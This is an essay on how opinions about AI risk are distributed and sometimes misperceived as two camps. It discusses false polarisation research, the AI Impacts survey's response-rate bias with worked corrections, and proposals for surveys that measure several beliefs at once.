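Labels such as "doomer" also sort people into camps, although their views fall along a scale. If someone puts the risk at 10 percent and wants stricter testing, opponents may call them a doomer, while people who want a global halt may call them complacent. That person can accept one of the labels or say less.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, describe this danger in the quarrel between AI ethicists and AI safety researchers. They think traditional and social media overstate the conflict, and that the stereotypes could become self-fulfilling. People may hide disagreements with their own side because each believes they are the only one who disagrees (pluralistic ignorance). Bristow and colleagues recommend that people say openly when they agree with the other side. They draw on research about political conflict, but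 don't measure whether labels have changed anyone's views on AI.

The division between AI safety and AI ethics exists in research as well as in media coverage. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that over 80 percent of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields. How far this exceeds chance depends on the fields' relative sizes. If they were equally large and researchers chose partners at random, half of collaborations would stay within one field. If one field had 90 percent of the researchers, 82 percent would (0.9² + 0.1²). Co-authors also need the same skills, so working apart does not prove that the two groups hold opposed beliefs.

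*False polarisation* is the tendency to overestimate how extreme the other side is, or how far its views are from one's own. Psychologists have found that Americans overestimate the distance between Democrats and Republicans, and that the people who see the widest gap tend to be the most politically active. One explanation, from *(Mis)estimating Affective Polarization* by Druckman, Klar and colleagues, is that when people think about the other party, they picture politically engaged ideologues, who are the exception among its voters. Participants' hostility fell sharply when they learned what typical voters were like.

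Political scientists disagree about how people misjudge political parties. Some newer experiments found little sign that Americans misjudge how extreme the average Republican or Democrat is, but they did find that Americans greatly underestimate how much opinion varies within each party. Underestimating this variation seems especially easy with AI. The phrase "people worried about AI" brings Yudkowsky to mind, although the 2026 safety leaders gave risk estimates ranging from 5 to 95 percent.

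The closest research on AI is *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026), which reports an online survey of 309 people and three laboratory experiments. Participants consistently underestimated how positively others felt about AI, which made them less willing to adopt it. The study did not ask them to guess anyone's view of extinction or superintelligence. A direct test would ask worried and unworried people to guess each other's estimates of both, then compare the guesses with the real answers.

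Experts may make smaller errors, since few of AI Impacts' respondents thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical researcher about dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's participants could also state each other's arguments accurately after two months of discussion, which is practice that most people who argue on X haven't had.

Party politics could eventually make the AI camps more real. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about whom they expect AI to help and harm. It found that a significant part of the public sees AI as a threat to consumers and workers, and that these beliefs already align with political preferences. But these findings are about economic winners and losers, and people can disagree about those without disagreeing about the risk of extinction.

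### Who answers the survey

Surveys also have a selection problem. Only 15 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. A commenter called lilly argued under Grace's summary of the results that researchers who weren't worried were less likely to respond. She pointed out that many medical journals refuse to publish surveys with response rates below 60 percent. A computer science professor she knew also thought the reported level of concern didn't match what they heard from friends and colleagues.

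Christiano replied by asking how large the bias could be. About 40 percent of respondents had given at least a 10 percent chance to extinction or a similarly bad outcome. Suppose that the true share of such researchers is p, and that they are k times as likely to answer as everyone else. The survey then reports a share of

kp / (kp + 1 − p)

Setting this equal to 0.4 gives the true share for each value of k:

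| How likely worried researchers are to answer, compared with others | True share, if the survey reports 40% |
|---|---|
| Two thirds as likely | 50% |
| Equally likely | 40% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 31% |
| Twice as likely | 25% |
| Three times as likely | 18% |

Christiano rounded the last figure to 20 percent. He thought even a twofold bias would be surprising, and a threefold bias implausibly large. With an overall response rate of 15 percent, a threefold bias would mean that about one in three worried researchers answered, compared with one in nine of the others.

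His main reason was that the invitation described a survey about "progress in AI", so people deciding whether to take part did not know that it would ask about extinction. Hardly anyone skipped questions after starting. Payment should also have attracted people whatever their views. The largest differences he knew of between demographic groups, such as academics and industry researchers, were about 1.5-fold, and he doubted that an opinion about risk would matter more than that. (If one opinion doubled the response rate, many other traits should have similarly large effects, and they can't all do so at once.)

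The wording of the invitation is the strongest of these reasons. The demographic comparison is weaker, because people's opinions about a survey's subject could affect their willingness to answer more than their seniority does. The extinction figures from earlier rounds also got a lot of press, so some researchers may have guessed what the survey was about. Christiano acknowledged this possibility but thought it was unclear which way it would shift the results.

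Lilly proposed inviting a smaller random sample and paying each person more, perhaps $100, to raise the response rate. Grace answered that AI Impacts had tried $100 the year before and that this had, if anything, lowered the rate. Christiano still thought a smaller, better-paid sample could be a good way to measure the bias.

Even threefold bias would not turn the researchers into two camps. Applying it to the 2023 answers about an extremely bad outcome, and counting everyone who gave at least 10 percent as worried, changes the distribution as follows:

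| Probability of an extremely bad outcome | Reported | After correcting for threefold bias |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 42% | 56% |
| 5% to just under 10% | 20% | 27% |
| 10% to just under 25% | 28% | 12.5% |
| 25% or more | 10% | 4.5% |

The share between 5 and 25 percent falls from 48 to about 39 percent, so the middle is still large, and no second peak appears. The correction mostly enlarges the group near zero. It would support Yglesias's view only if the missing researchers also doubted that powerful AI was coming. They might, since researchers who think the whole subject is silly have a reason to ignore both the survey and the argument on X. If so, they would be underrepresented in both surveys and public debate.

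Non-response can also hide uncertainty. Another commenter noted that women gave less certain forecasts and were less likely to respond, so weighting the answers to correct for this would probably widen the range of predictions. Christiano thought a bigger difficulty was that most respondents had never thought in depth about the long-term effects of AI. Their intermediate answers may be first reactions, which are evidence against two firm camps but don't show that respondents hold a carefully considered middle position.

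### Several scales at once

A survey can avoid sorting people into preset camps by asking about several beliefs separately and publishing which combinations people hold. *Survey: Mapping AI beliefs across six dimensions*, announced on LessWrong, places each person on six scales, including one for whether artificial systems could ever be conscious. Its format imitates online political quizzes such as 8values. The announcement describes a pilot and gives no results.

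Six scales give much more detail than a label, since dividing each into a high half and a low half produces 64 possible combinations. If people formed two perfectly consistent camps, they would fall into only two of these. If the six beliefs were unrelated and each scale divided people equally, those two combinations would contain about 3 percent of respondents. The actual share would show how closely the beliefs go together, but finding out whether people cluster at the ends of each scale would require the full range of answers.

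One participant in the discussion of the Munk Debate accepted that AI poses an existential risk, but not through misaligned goals, and put the risk at no more than 0.01 percent. They also said that their disagreements with other LessWrong users would mostly stay the same however capable AI turned out to be. On a single scale from "doomer" to "sceptic", they would look like someone who doubts AI's power, even though their low estimate doesn't depend on that doubt.

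A quiz on LessWrong would still attract people who enjoy arguing about AI, so its results could not show how common each combination of beliefs is among researchers or the public. AI Impacts or a polling firm could survey a random sample using the same scales.
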